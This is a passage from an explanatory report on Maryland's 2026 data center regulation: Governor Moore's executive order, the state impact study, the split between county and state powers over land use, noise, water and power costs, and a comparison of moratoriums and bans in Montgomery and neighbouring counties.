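Environmental groups have split over Moore's order. The Chesapeake Bay Foundation called it "a step in the right direction". Others told Barnes it was too vague and want lawmakers to pass a statewide pause. On August 27, before Moore acted, 64 groups asked him and the legislature for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *60+ MD Groups Urge Moore, Legislature to Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026). His order did not impose one, as Willis and Wintrode (2026) reported in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*. Steven Findlay of the Sugarloaf Citizens Association read the order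 twice and said it was like reading quantum physics.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a campus with 250 jobs lets Marylanders "share in the economic benefits", and the value of a rating system depends on its standards. Pennsylvania's governor signed a firmer order in August. Conduit Street reported that the order requires developers to secure local approval and sign legally binding commitments before the state will review their permits. It also prohibits nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. Dickerson's residents have complained about such agreements since February.

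Moore also plans to ask the legislature to repeal the state's 2020 sales tax exemption for data centers, according to *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* (Ramirez, 2026). If the exemption were repealed, a tenant that bought $1 billion of computers would owe $60 million under Maryland's 6% sales tax, which it might now avoid. The money would go to the state, not the county, and the tax would make Dickerson somewhat less attractive.

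### The state study

Several council members wanted to see a state study before writing rules, and Fani-González cited it as a reason to reject a county task force. House Bill 270 ordered the study. Moore vetoed the bill, but lawmakers overrode the veto in a special session in December 2025, according to Route Fifty's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026). Azha says the study covers the industry's effects on air, water, the Chesapeake Bay and the power grid.

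The state's report was due September 1, 2026. MeriTalk reported in the summer that the state was still completing it, and it isn't clear whether it came out on time. Any delay would hurt Montgomery more than a county that had done its own research.

Even a good statewide study can't answer the main questions about Dickerson. It could estimate how much water data centers typically evaporate or how they affect regional power prices, but it is unlikely to determine whether the Potomac is deep enough at one intake in a dry September, or how far fan noise would carry across the fields around the old coal plant. The county would have to pay for that research itself or require Atmosphere to pay for an independent reviewer.

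### What the county can and can't decide

State senator Katie Fry Hester, who led the legislature's work on data centers, told Azha that counties have authority over land and noise and can set tougher limits than the state does. Counties don't control most of the cost of electricity.

| Question | Who decides | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location, setbacks and screening | County council | Large data centers banned in every zone |
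| Noise | County | General noise ordinance, with no data center standard |
| Taking water from the Potomac and returning it | Maryland Department of the Environment | Atmosphere's applications apparently still pending |
| Who pays for local power lines | Maryland Public Service Commission | Drafting rules for data centers in July |
| Transmission, capacity and energy costs | Federal regulators, through grid operators such as PJM | Regulators had ordered reform proposals by July |
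| Sales tax exemption | General Assembly | Moore wants to repeal it |

David Lapp, whose state office represents residential electricity customers, told Azha that moratoriums are useful because the rules to protect those customers are unfinished, and delay "provides more time to lock in those protections". This is a better argument for Montgomery's pause than the claim that it will lower bills, because the county can't set electricity rates but can wait for those who do to finish the rules. Governors in PJM's territory have also asked PJM to work directly with the states to keep data centers' costs from falling on consumers, according to *Governor Moore Joins Regional Governors*, from the Office of Governor Wes Moore.

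But a county pause can't control costs that arise elsewhere. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the Prince George's council, said data centers in neighboring places already make her residents pay more because "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in". She wants national regulation.

A state registry that starts in January 2027 should provide better information before 2028 about data centers and their energy and water use. Hester said it would expose "phantom load", the extra demand that appears when a developer asks several utilities to serve a single project. Double counting matters because PJM buys capacity to meet forecasts. News From The States reported in January that PJM had projected nearly 5,100 megawatts of additional data center demand and had come up short of power, amid worries that the forecast counted some projects more than once. Hester told The Daily Record (2026) that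 planners are making billion-dollar decisions without knowing which projects are real.

The county's authority to set energy and water standards is uncertain. The sponsors of the January draft first called both subjects beyond the scope of zoning, then proposed rules for both in April. A county can often attach conditions to a land use that it could prohibit, but a developer could argue that a clean-power rule is utility regulation, which belongs to the state. Because the council adopted a ban, it did not have to test this argument. If the permanent rules include a clean-energy standard, the county's lawyers should first determine whether the county can impose one, or ask the legislature for explicit authority in its 2027 session.

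### What other counties chose

Montgomery is one of many Maryland counties that stopped data centers in 2026. Anne Arundel's council voted unanimously on September 21 for a 15-month moratorium that exempts expansions of existing facilities (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Baltimore County's council extended its moratorium by a year the next night (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

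WTOP's *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026) reports that the county council passed a two-year moratorium on July 7. The moratorium was still in force on September 1, when one council member was urging the county to plan for future data centers, according to WCBM's *Prince George’s County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026). The entries for Frederick and Harford come from WCBM's July article *More Maryland counties take action, pausing data center development* (2026).

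| County | Length | What it covers | Exemptions | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 18 months, plus a zoning ban with no end date | 25 megawatts or more | Existing data centers; projects with building permits (moratorium only) | In force |
| Prince George's | Two years | Hyperscale development; megawatt threshold unclear | Unclear | In force in September; due to end in mid-2028 |
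| Anne Arundel | 15 months | Data center development; threshold unclear | Expansions of existing facilities | Passed in September; due to end around the end of 2027 |
| Baltimore County | One-year extension | Data center development; threshold unclear | Unclear | Extended in September |
| Frederick | Until December 31, 2026 | New applications | Apparently, applications already filed | Announced by July; renewal unclear |
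| Harford | Permanent ban | Data centers; threshold unclear | Unclear | Adopted by July |

Montgomery's path was most like Prince George's. In both counties, the executive ordered a hold on permits and the council followed with a longer one. Oriadha wanted a full ban but accepted two years as a compromise, much as Jawando accepted 18 months.

Because of Montgomery's zoning ban, the council will have to act to allow large data centers after the moratorium ends. In counties that only paused, ordinary zoning applies again when the moratorium ends unless the council acts to keep data centers out. Harford County also has a ban, which it presented as a conclusion. County Executive Bob Cassilly said officials couldn't find a way to both protect residents and accommodate data centers. Montgomery's council adopted its ban before doing the research.

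Montgomery is also stricter than Anne Arundel about expanding existing data centers. Anne Arundel allows expansion during the pause, while Montgomery probably doesn't if it would bring a data center to 25 megawatts or more.

Frederick County, just north of Dickerson, has already decided where to allow data centers, a choice that Montgomery postponed. Its zoning restricts them to an area north of Adamstown. Opponents collected signatures to put the decision on the ballot, but Maryland's highest court ruled that voters couldn't decide it. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater then paused new applications until the end of 2026 to give the county time to consider residents' concerns and the state study. If she lets the pause expire, developers could file new plans in Frederick more than a year before Montgomery's moratorium ends, and Dickerson would be downstream of whatever they build.
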